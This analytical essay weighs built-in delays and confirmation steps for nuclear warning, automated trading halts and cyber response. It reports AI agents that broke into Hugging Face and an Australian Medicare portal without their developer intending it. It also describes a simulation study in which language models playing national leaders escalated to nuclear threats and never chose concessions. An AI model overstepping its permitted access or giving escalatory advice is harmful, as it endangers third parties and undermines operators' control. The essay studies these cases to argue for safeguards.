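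Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, recommend "default-to-delay" logic for nuclear command systems, in which unusual inputs trigger an automatic slowdown instead of a faster alert. They compare it to what Petrov did by instinct. This has an advantage over a fixed five-second minimum because it delays only the doubtful cases.

A slowdown can create time where policy sets the limit, for example by holding back a target until someone has a new photograph. In nuclear warning, it cannot slow the missile, so it would use up part of the decision window and is worthwhile only if better evidence is on its way. The slowdown also depends on the software detecting unusual inputs. A system that is wrong but confident would raise its alert without delay, and an enemy who learned which inputs count as unusual could supply them to stall a response.

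### Language models with a deadline

A commander short of time may ask an AI system what to do, so it matters whether the deadline also changes the advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's move, then choose an action and explain how it fitted that prediction.

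Nine games had no stated deadline, though play stopped after 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew of a final turn, after which the side that was behind would lose. Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see. The first use of a tactical nuclear weapon scored 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850, and all-out war scored 1,000.

| Model | Wins against other models without a deadline | Wins against other models with a deadline | Typical highest action in a game |
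|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Its highest action never exceeded 450 without a deadline and was never below 450 with one. In one deadline game it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", a fair description of the danger. Gemini and Claude were willing to use nuclear weapons with or without a deadline.

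The models went through the same steps on every turn in both kinds of game, so the deadline did not give them less time to think. It reduced the value of waiting, because a losing side near the final turn had nothing to gain from restraint. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. The closest real parallel is a leader who expects to lose the country's silo missiles at a known minute. If the parallel holds, removing the deadline by relying on forces that can survive an attack would do more to prevent a rash choice than giving the leader a few more minutes.

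The study's design weakens even this reading. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, including a struggle for a regime's survival and a fear of a first strike, which might have pushed the models to escalate even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the effects of deadline and scenario cannot be fully separated, though he thinks the deadlines explain most of the shift. The sample is also small. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split in wins as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur about 6% of the time.

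The rules also favored aggression, since the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory. Payne added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

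The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which is troubling in an adviser. Retellings have made these results sound worse. Nazir and Imtiaz, for example, write that no model ever chose de-escalation under acute pressure.

Payne's games also provide evidence on whether a pause with a task restrains a machine. Every model had to reflect before every move, and the reflection was often good. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Payne ran no games without the reflection step, so the models might have behaved even worse without it. But an AI adviser can clearly express doubts about its own judgment and still give incautious advice.

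Simulated play differs greatly from real command. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger lies with human leaders, who are unlikely to hand that decision to AI. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. A president would also have advisers, allies and a reason to fear dying. Newer models have since replaced the three tested and may behave differently.

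The most useful finding is probably about how staff word questions to an AI adviser. If a model's advice depends on whether the prompt mentions a deadline, an officer could ask for options twice, once with the deadline and once without, and show the commander both answers. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits for the same reason. The second query would take seconds, and a large difference between the answers would be a warning not to rely on either.

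Research with human players is less advanced. The European Leadership Network (2026) ran a workshop in which military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers took part in a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Participants then discussed how ambiguity, group dynamics and the AI's output had shaped their judgment. Such discussions can help researchers decide what to test, but measuring the value of extra time would require giving groups the same crisis with different deadlines.

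### Biases that more time may not remove

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) doubt that better information will be enough. They argue that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, and that leaders can misjudge even accurate information. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official reads more into the movement than the detection supports. A pause might let an official catch up on messages, but the official will fall further behind if more arrive during the pause than anyone can read.

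Slovic and Lin rely on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. One group learned that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it. Another group learned that it would kill 2 million, and 27.6% supported it. Support was almost the same even though the death toll was 20 times higher. They call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings stop growing in proportion to the number of victims.

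No AI was involved and the casualty figures were explicit, so false information can't explain the result. But the experiment did not vary how long people had to decide, so it can't show that the bias survives an extra hour. The case that it would is more theoretical. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) warned that slow, deliberate thinking can fail just as fast, intuitive thinking can, because attitudes people don't notice can lead them to considered decisions that violate their own values. A president determined to save American troops might spend the extra hour finding better reasons for the first choice.

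In a second stage of the survey, which came closer to testing a pause with a task, participants revisited their decision with the two strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so the comparison did make them notice the numbers. But it also introduced a new bias by making the smaller strike look moderate, and support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for that strike.

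The design of the task therefore influences the decision as much as the length of the pause does. This is a practical concern because the new American emphasis on limited strikes would give a president more small nuclear options. If staff spent an extra hour comparing those options only with larger ones, the president could become more willing to order a nuclear strike.

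## Trading halts as a delay imposed on machines

Stock exchanges have paused fast automated trading for years, and they keep a record of every trade. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, draws on markets to warn of a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other and escalate faster than people can follow. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, but "there's no good way to do that in warfare".

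Others are more hopeful. In 2015, Defense One published a proposal for a "human circuit breaker" that would let a person shut down autonomous weapons, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has suggested adapting market circuit breakers to military AI.

### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

Markets were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

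That instruction was risky because volume doesn't show how many people want to buy. If trading firms pass the same contracts back and forth, volume can double without any new long-term buyers, and the software then sells twice as fast. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 or so contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. The firms that trade in and out all day could not fill the gap. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

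By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, described the last moments to Congress. Several sellers pushed the price down to 1,062, which set off a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. That sale drove the price to 1,058.25 and set off another stop-loss order, which took it to 1,056. The price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second.

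Exchange software then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades until it reopened the market with an auction. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, barely above where it had stopped, and the price rose 40 points in the next three minutes. By 3:08 it was close to its level before the plunge.

Duffy credited the pause with helping the recovery, though he was defending his own exchange. His timeline shows buyers returning just before the pause began, so prices might have turned without it. But the pause did stop one sale from setting off the next and gave buyers time to place orders, so it probably helped, though a single episode can't show how much.

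The five seconds happen to match the minimum wait that ARI wants before a machine-recommended strike, but the two delays would work differently. During the exchange's pause, new orders supplied the missing information and the auction turned them into a price, so nobody needed to think. An officer waiting five seconds before a strike may receive no new information. The exchange's pause was also automatic, which makes it a poor precedent for a *human* circuit breaker and better evidence for automatic limits that stop machines first and leave people to investigate afterward.

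Scharre's comparison is strongest on how the crash began. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, found no evidence of a mistyped order or hacking. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Systems that all work as designed can still produce a disaster together, and testing each one separately might not reveal the risk.

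### When only one market stops

The pause covered the futures but not the shares. All 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index hit their lowest share prices after futures trading had stopped. Procter & Gamble reached its low nearly two minutes after the pause began, 36% below its price at 2:40. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

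The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in a share when the price moved too quickly. But it could not slow trading on other exchanges, so orders for the same share could go there for immediate execution. Duffy said this made some of the falls worse. The CFTC and SEC reported that opinion was divided, since the slowdown may also have attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

The market-wide circuit breakers, which regulators and exchanges had introduced after the crash of October 1987, did not halt trading on May 6. The Dow fell just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have triggered them.

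### The rules that followed

Regulators and exchanges then added pauses for individual shares. The current version, called limit up-limit down, sets a band around each share's recent price. For large companies whose shares cost more than $3, the band is 5% either way for most of the day (Moise, 2023). If buying or selling interest moves outside the band, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. A longer pause follows only if the problem persists. The 15 seconds act as a confirmation step, because a momentary gap in orders usually closes by itself.

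*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that having trading pauses in place changes how traders behave, so the pauses can affect a market even on days when none occurs.

Exchanges also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The rules had their first serious test in March 2020, when trading halted four times as the pandemic spread. The figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

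| Date in 2020 | Trading halted at | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days in 2020, the index ended below the level that had stopped trading. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the bad news was real and a pause could not remove it. In 2010, prices had fallen much further than the news justified, so they recovered once the chain of automatic selling broke.

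The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that run the halts and from large trading and investment firms, so they were partly judging their own system. Their main evidence was that prices became steadier after trading resumed, which might have happened anyway once the rush at the opening passed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is more useful because it tries to isolate the effect of the halts. It finds that they made prices more volatile immediately after reopening, but also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen hardest and stabilized the market overall.

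The halts also didn't take effect in every market at once. Stock exchanges received an automatic message to stop, but CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. Later that year, CME arranged for its futures to reopen five minutes before shares do, to give stock traders a fresh price to work from.

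### Selling before the door closes

China tried a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It halted trading on January 4 and 7, and the authorities withdrew it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market and contributed to more volatility and speculation. *Herding boosts too-connected-to-fail risk in stock market of China* (2017) also says the halts intensified panic.

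The usual explanation is the "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes the price toward the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports that market data support the model's predictions that volatility and trading both rise sharply as the price nears the threshold.

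A much simpler model shows how the fear of a halt could feed on itself. Suppose the chance of a halt would be 10% if nobody sold early. Early selling adds k percentage points for every point of risk that traders expect. If traders correctly predict the result, the chance of a halt, x, satisfies

x = 10% + kx, so x = 10% / (1 − k).

With k at 0.5, the chance of a halt doubles to 20%. It rises to 50% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9, although the underlying danger hasn't changed.

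A rush to trade before a halt begins has the same logic as the re-arming race that opponents of de-alerting fear. A commander who knew that automated weapons would stop firing after the third ship was lost would have a reason to fire as much as possible after the second.

However, the evidence that traders rush to trade before a halt is mixed. A study by the research arm of the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before market-wide halts, Markets Media reported. Three of the four American halts in March 2020 are a weak test because they came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build. China's limits on the daily price moves of individual shares seem to work differently from its market-wide halt. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds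 that traders calmed down as a share neared its limit, especially when the price was falling.

It is also hard to say how much of the selling in China the circuit breaker caused, because investors were already nervous and the experiment involved only two days. But the magnet effect is plausible enough that designers should plan for it. The danger is probably greatest when people can see a halt coming and expect it to last. A seller has little reason to hurry before a five-second pause, but much more before a halt that might last until the next day. A military pause long enough for governments to talk would be closer to the longer halt.

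### What hostile states lack

Trading halts depend on conditions that regulators and exchanges spent decades building.

| Condition | American markets | Hostile states |
|---|---|---|
| One authority over everyone | Regulators can bind all the exchanges | Nobody can order both militaries to stop |
| A shared clock | Exchanges get the same halt message and reopening time | Both can keep accurate time, but they have no common signal to stop |
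| Losses that can be recovered | Exchanges can cancel trades, and investors can earn money back | Some moves are reversible, but deaths are not |
| A clear trigger | A 7% fall in one published index | No agreed measure of escalation |

The most serious problem is that states have no equivalent of the regulator an exchange would face if it ignored a halt, and a state that ignored one might win a battle. A pause also rarely suits both sides equally, since it gives the weaker side time to regroup. Even among cooperative American exchanges in 2010, when one slowed trading, orders moved to the others. Scharre describes similar pressure in war, where a military that distrusts fast machines may still adopt them to keep up with a rival.

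States could come closer to pausing at the same time by agreeing on a channel for announcing a pause and rehearsing its use, as American exchanges do four times a year. But a one-minute lag, which did little harm when CME was late to halt trading in its futures, could be long enough for a missile to reach a nearby ship.

A trigger for a military pause would be harder to agree on than one for a trading halt. Computers recalculate the S&P 500 every second, and everyone sees the same number, but two navies would have different radar pictures and might disagree about who fired first. They could choose something more visible, such as a drone crossing a marked line, but either side could then stay just short of the line or cross it deliberately to force a pause.

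Recoverable losses may be the easiest condition to copy in part. Automated systems could track a ship, jam a sensor or send a drone to a holding position, then pause before firing, while both sides could still back down. Once one side has killed people, nobody can undo the deaths the way stock markets canceled their worst trades in 2010.

A state can still put a circuit breaker on its own forces. Its commanders have the authority to order a halt, can define what triggers it and can send a common stop signal. For example, they could make a drone swarm stop firing after an unusually fast burst of engagements until a person has checked the cause. CME's pause was similar in that the exchange acted alone.

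Such a breaker could end a flash war if the other side's machines were only responding to the first side's moves, because pausing one side's machines would break the loop. It would not stop a deliberate attack. An enemy who learned what triggers the breaker could also provoke a pause and strike during it, so close-in defenses would need to keep running. These limits make the breaker more suitable for patrols and standoffs, where an accidental exchange is the main danger, than for a war already under way.

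## Delay in cyber response

Many companies already run a one-sided circuit breaker on their own networks. When a laptop behaves strangely, security software disconnects it from the network, and a person investigates afterward. The company needs nobody else's agreement because the containment affects only its own machines.

### What waiting costs for each response

A defender can also act outside its own network. It can break into the systems an attacker is using and disrupt them, for example by wiping a server that sends commands to hijacked computers. Or it can retaliate by other means, punishing the people responsible through sanctions, criminal charges or, at the extreme, a military strike.

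| Response | Cost of waiting | Can the defender undo it? | What the defender must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | High, since an intruder can spread within minutes | Usually, by reconnecting the machine, though some lost service is gone for good | That something is wrong on this machine |
| Disruption | Low once containment has worked, higher if the attack is still running | Partly; deleted data may be unrecoverable | Which computers the attacker is using, who owns them and what else runs on them |
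| Retaliation by other means | Low for weeks or longer | Sanctions, yes; a military strike, no | Who ordered the attack, and whether anybody did |

Disruption is the hardest to judge. In the fall of 2020 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, interfered with Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Press reports described the effect as temporary. If a disruption lasts only days, an extra day of review does little harm unless the timing matters, as it did then because an election was weeks away. Disruption can also deprive defenders of intelligence, because those who are quietly watching an attacker's server lose their view of other victims when somebody wipes it.

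Retaliation is mainly meant to discourage the next attack, so a month's delay does little to weaken it. American prosecutors have charged foreign hackers years after their attacks.

### Minutes to spread, days or months to name

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. For criminals it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike sells fast defenses and draws on its own cases, but attacks are probably getting faster.

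If breakout times follow an exponential distribution with that average, the chance that an intruder has spread within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/29).

| Minutes from first access to containment | Chance the intruder has already spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 30 | 64% |
| 60 | 87% |

An analyst who needs half an hour to approve each isolation would be too late nearly two-thirds of the time. The true share is likely higher, because this estimate counts time from when the intruder gets in, and the alarm may come later.

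Some criminals specialize in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, based on data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The change still matters for delay, because defenders once had hours to deal with a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrived.

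Cutting ten minutes from an approval can speed up the response to a detected intrusion, but it does not shorten the time before detection. In Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. For spies and for North Koreans posing as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days.

Nobody seems to publish a comparable average for attribution, and individual cases vary widely. In February 2025 the FBI took five days to blame North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Norway's security service took about four months to blame pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam that April. Governments often identify the attacker before they say so publicly, so these dates somewhat overstate the time attribution takes. Even so, five days is about 250 times the average breakout time, so a defender who waited for attribution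 before containing an intrusion would lose the network.

Extra time can change the conclusion about who carried out an attack. When malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, some of its code pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed the following month that somebody had forged the clues, and the US government later charged Russian military officers. A government that retaliated in the first week because of the code could have hit the wrong country.

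### Two intrusions that nobody ordered

Attribution usually means identifying which state or criminal gang was responsible for an intrusion, but two intrusions in 2026 came from OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had not intended either intrusion.

The first to become public was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent over a weekend. By then the company had removed the intruder and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agent ran on or who was behind it.

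OpenAI didn't know at first that its own models were responsible, either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its staff made the connection on July 20, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack and that it had been testing their hacking ability.

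Hugging Face had contained the attack about a week before anyone could name the attacker, and waiting to identify the attacker did no apparent harm. A quick response beyond its own network could have done a lot of harm, because a counterattack might have first hit computers between OpenAI and Hugging Face that belonged to uninvolved companies.

Retaliation against a state would have been worse. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) discussed the prospect of state hackers and criminals using similar tools, and a worried official might have suspected the same groups. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, imagined the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and wrote that it "would be an international crisis". If the US government had guessed that week that China was responsible and retaliated, it would have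 punished a foreign government for an American company's test.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterward that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports. The suspicion was correct, but it was only a reason to ask the labs and would have been poor grounds for anything stronger.

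The Australian case began earlier and took much longer to surface. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved some nonpublic files. The government has found no sign that the agent reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the agency in charge until September 10. The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

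| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11 to 13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI knew its agent was responsible | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Victim learned who was responsible | July 20 | September 11 |
| Public learned who was responsible | July 21 | September 24 |
| Time from start of intrusion until the victim knew | 9 days | 84 days |

The start date for Hugging Face comes from its co-founder, in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in that report but did not specify them.

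Some questions about the intrusion in Australia were still open after 84 days. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22. Australia's agencies had missed the intrusion. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which handles cyber intelligence and defense, published a note about the Hugging Face attack, apparently unaware that another OpenAI agent had entered a government system five weeks earlier.

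If the directorate had caught the intruder in June, it would have seen somebody unknown copying government files, which looks a lot like espionage. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a reporter asks whether a state was behind the breach, even after Anthony Albanese had named OpenAI. Australia responded with a task force, a complaint to OpenAI's chief executive and an inquiry into possible crimes. All of these could wait until the facts were known, and a mistake in any of them would have been easy to correct.

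The more dangerous case is an American company's AI agent getting into a Chinese or Russian ministry's network. Officials there might well assume that an American spy agency had sent it. The US government would truthfully deny this, but it wouldn't know what had happened, because the company might not know yet. A hotline between the two governments would therefore be of limited use.

Both victims learned the truth because OpenAI told them. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* argues that without this disclosure, the usual clues to an attacker's identity would have been weak. CNAS (2026), a defense think tank, warns that AI companies may not always report the incidents they find. So the most useful confirmation step for an intrusion by AI agents may be for investigators to ask every company that runs such agents to search its logs, with a law requiring the companies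 to answer within days. This would not cover a model that somebody downloaded and ran privately, and a company might search badly. But once OpenAI's staff looked, they found the first clues to the Hugging Face attack over a single weekend.

### How Washington added a delay and then shortened it

The American government has debated for more than a decade how many people must approve a cyber operation against foreign computers. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, issued in October 2012 and published by The Guardian the following year after a leak, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. Several agencies reviewed proposals first. Defensive steps could move faster than offensive ones, because the directive exempted ordinary defense of the government's own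 networks and let the defense secretary act without the president in some emergencies, as long as the action was limited and unlikely to kill anyone.

Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State is a good example of what the review could catch and of its drawbacks. Some of the group's propaganda was on servers in other countries, including European allies. The Washington Post later reported that the CIA, the FBI and the State Department wanted to warn those countries before Cyber Command deleted anything, while the Pentagon thought this unnecessary. Somebody outside the military should know about an operation on an ally's territory, although officers who want to act tend to see such arguments between agencies as obstruction.

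In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes the memorandum as letting the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without prior White House approval. The Pentagon's general counsel described it more narrowly in 2020, saying it delegated "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations. Also in August 2018, Congress authorized the military to act in foreign networks against active, systematic and ongoing campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The law assumes the government already knows which country is behind a campaign.

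Operations became more frequent. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election. Supporters of delegation argue that a target may move while committees meet, and that under the old process any agency could stop an operation by prolonging the discussion. They also point out that the increase produced no visible escalation. This is some evidence for their view, but most operations are secret, and the publicly known ones were fairly mild. Critics worry more about the rare operation that damages the wrong network or exposes another agency's spying, and review by several agencies is good at catching such problems. The Biden administration reconsidered the delegation, and press reports in 2022 suggested that it left most of the Pentagon's authority in place.

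The latest change concerns private companies, which American law had barred from hacking back. On August 12, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, with a classified annex, that lets vetted firms operate against foreign criminal organizations under government control, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The firms may spy on a target's systems or carry out "cyber effects operations", which SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) describes as disrupting or destroying those systems. The program keeps a confirmation step in which officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security must approve each package of operations in writing, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*. A legal alert, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum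 on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, concludes that the memorandum seems to avoid authorizing companies to hack back on their own.

Infosecurity Magazine reports worries that firms will misidentify targets and that operations will escalate hostilities rather than deter them. The Hugging Face case lends some support to the worry about misidentification. In the week before OpenAI came forward, an analyst could have plausibly argued that a new criminal group was responsible, and the approving officials would have needed some way to find out that no such group existed.

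An automatic counterattack would remove the approval step. In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told Wired about a National Security Agency program called MonsterMind. He said the software would scan internet traffic entering the United States for signs of an attack, block any attack it found, and possibly counterattack without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the software might then strike a Russian hospital.

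Much of this remains unconfirmed. The agency declined to comment, and no public document shows that MonsterMind went into service or that its automatic retaliation ever worked. It is also unclear whether retaliation meant damaging a computer or something milder. Automatic retaliation would have been hard to reconcile with the 2012 directive, under which an official was expected to decide even in emergencies. The account is best treated as a warning about a possible design, and Snowden's objection to that design holds whether or not anyone built it.

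### Contain at once, confirm before anything leaves

These differences suggest a rule that sets different delays for different actions. Software may immediately isolate a machine or block an account inside the defender's own network. Before any action that could alter or damage someone else's system, a named person must check who owns the target and what else depends on it, using evidence that did not come from the software that raised the alarm. Retaliation by other means must wait longer, until investigators know who was responsible.

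The rule fits the Hugging Face case well. The company needed speed inside its network, but nobody gained from speed outside it. After the attack, it improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, and it used AI to analyze its logs in hours instead of days. In the Australian case, requiring a fast response inside the network would have achieved nothing, because nobody noticed the intruder. If somebody had, requiring a delay before acting outside the network would still have prevented a mistaken reprisal.

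The boundary between a company's own systems and other people's can be unclear, because its data may sit on a cloud provider's machines and an attack may come through a supplier's account. A useful middle course is to ask the owner of a hijacked server to disconnect it. This can stop an attack nearly as well as breaking into the server would, and the owner may know, and can warn the defender, that the server runs something like a clinic's appointment system.

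Delay would also have helped at the source. A company could require confirmation before its own agents do anything that might alter an outside system. In the July test, a written rule would not have been enough without barriers that held, since OpenAI had already meant to keep the agents off the internet. A piece for the training institute SANS, by someone who helped write a study of the Hugging Face breach, recommends giving every agent a named human owner and giving someone the authority in advance to shut it down.

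### When containment does the damage

In May 2021 criminals put ransomware on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline itself for five days as a precaution, and gas stations in several states ran dry. Most of the public harm came from this containment measure, though it may have been sensible given what managers knew.

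How sure a defender should be depends on the machine. Let C be the harm from isolating a healthy machine, and B the harm that prompt isolation prevents when the intrusion is real. Isolation is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion exceeds

C / (C + B).

If isolating a laptop by mistake would lose $200 of work, and promptly isolating a compromised one would save $100,000, software should isolate the laptop even when the probability of compromise is only 0.2%. For a server that tells nurses which drugs to give, the harm from mistaken isolation could easily be as large as the benefit of prompt isolation, so the probability should be at least 50%. A company that uses the same threshold for every machine will either isolate laptops too late or isolate servers on too little evidence.

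For vital systems, partial containment is often better. Software could cut the drug server's connection to the internet but keep its connection to the wards. Operators also need a way to keep working when they must isolate a system. iTnews (2026) reports that Australian guidance in July 2026 told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to isolate systems for three months. An operator that has practiced this has a much smaller C and can safely let its software act on weaker evidence.

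One error can also affect many organizations when they use the same security software. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The fault did not involve containment, but software that can isolate machines could do similar harm by misjudging a harmless file. A cap on how many machines it may isolate per hour without human approval would limit the damage, much as trading halts stop a chain of automatic sales. But software responding to a real worm would quickly reach the cap, so someone must be on duty to lift it.

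### Intrusions into warning systems

The rule needs the most care when applied to missile-warning computers. Automatic isolation could cut off the satellite or radar display when officers need it to dismiss a false alarm. Suppose security software mistakenly cuts off each feed for one hour a year. If the errors are independent, the two outages will overlap about once in 4,400 years. But if the same software guards both feeds, a single bad update could cut off both at once.

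For these systems, the software should isolate a channel only after a backup has taken over, and a person should decide before it acts on the second channel. Somebody also has to tell the officers on the emergency call why a display went dark. Otherwise they might take the blank screen to mean that nothing is approaching, or that an attack has begun.

An intruder's purpose in a missile-warning network is hard to determine even after the intrusion is contained. Spies may only want to learn how the system works, but their access could also let them blind it. An official who treats the intrusion as preparation for war will be readier to believe the next false alarm. Confirming who broke in and why takes days, but a missile can arrive in half an hour. Officers would therefore do best to judge any reported launch on sensor data the intruder could not have reached, and identify the intruder later.

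### Attackers who plan around the pause

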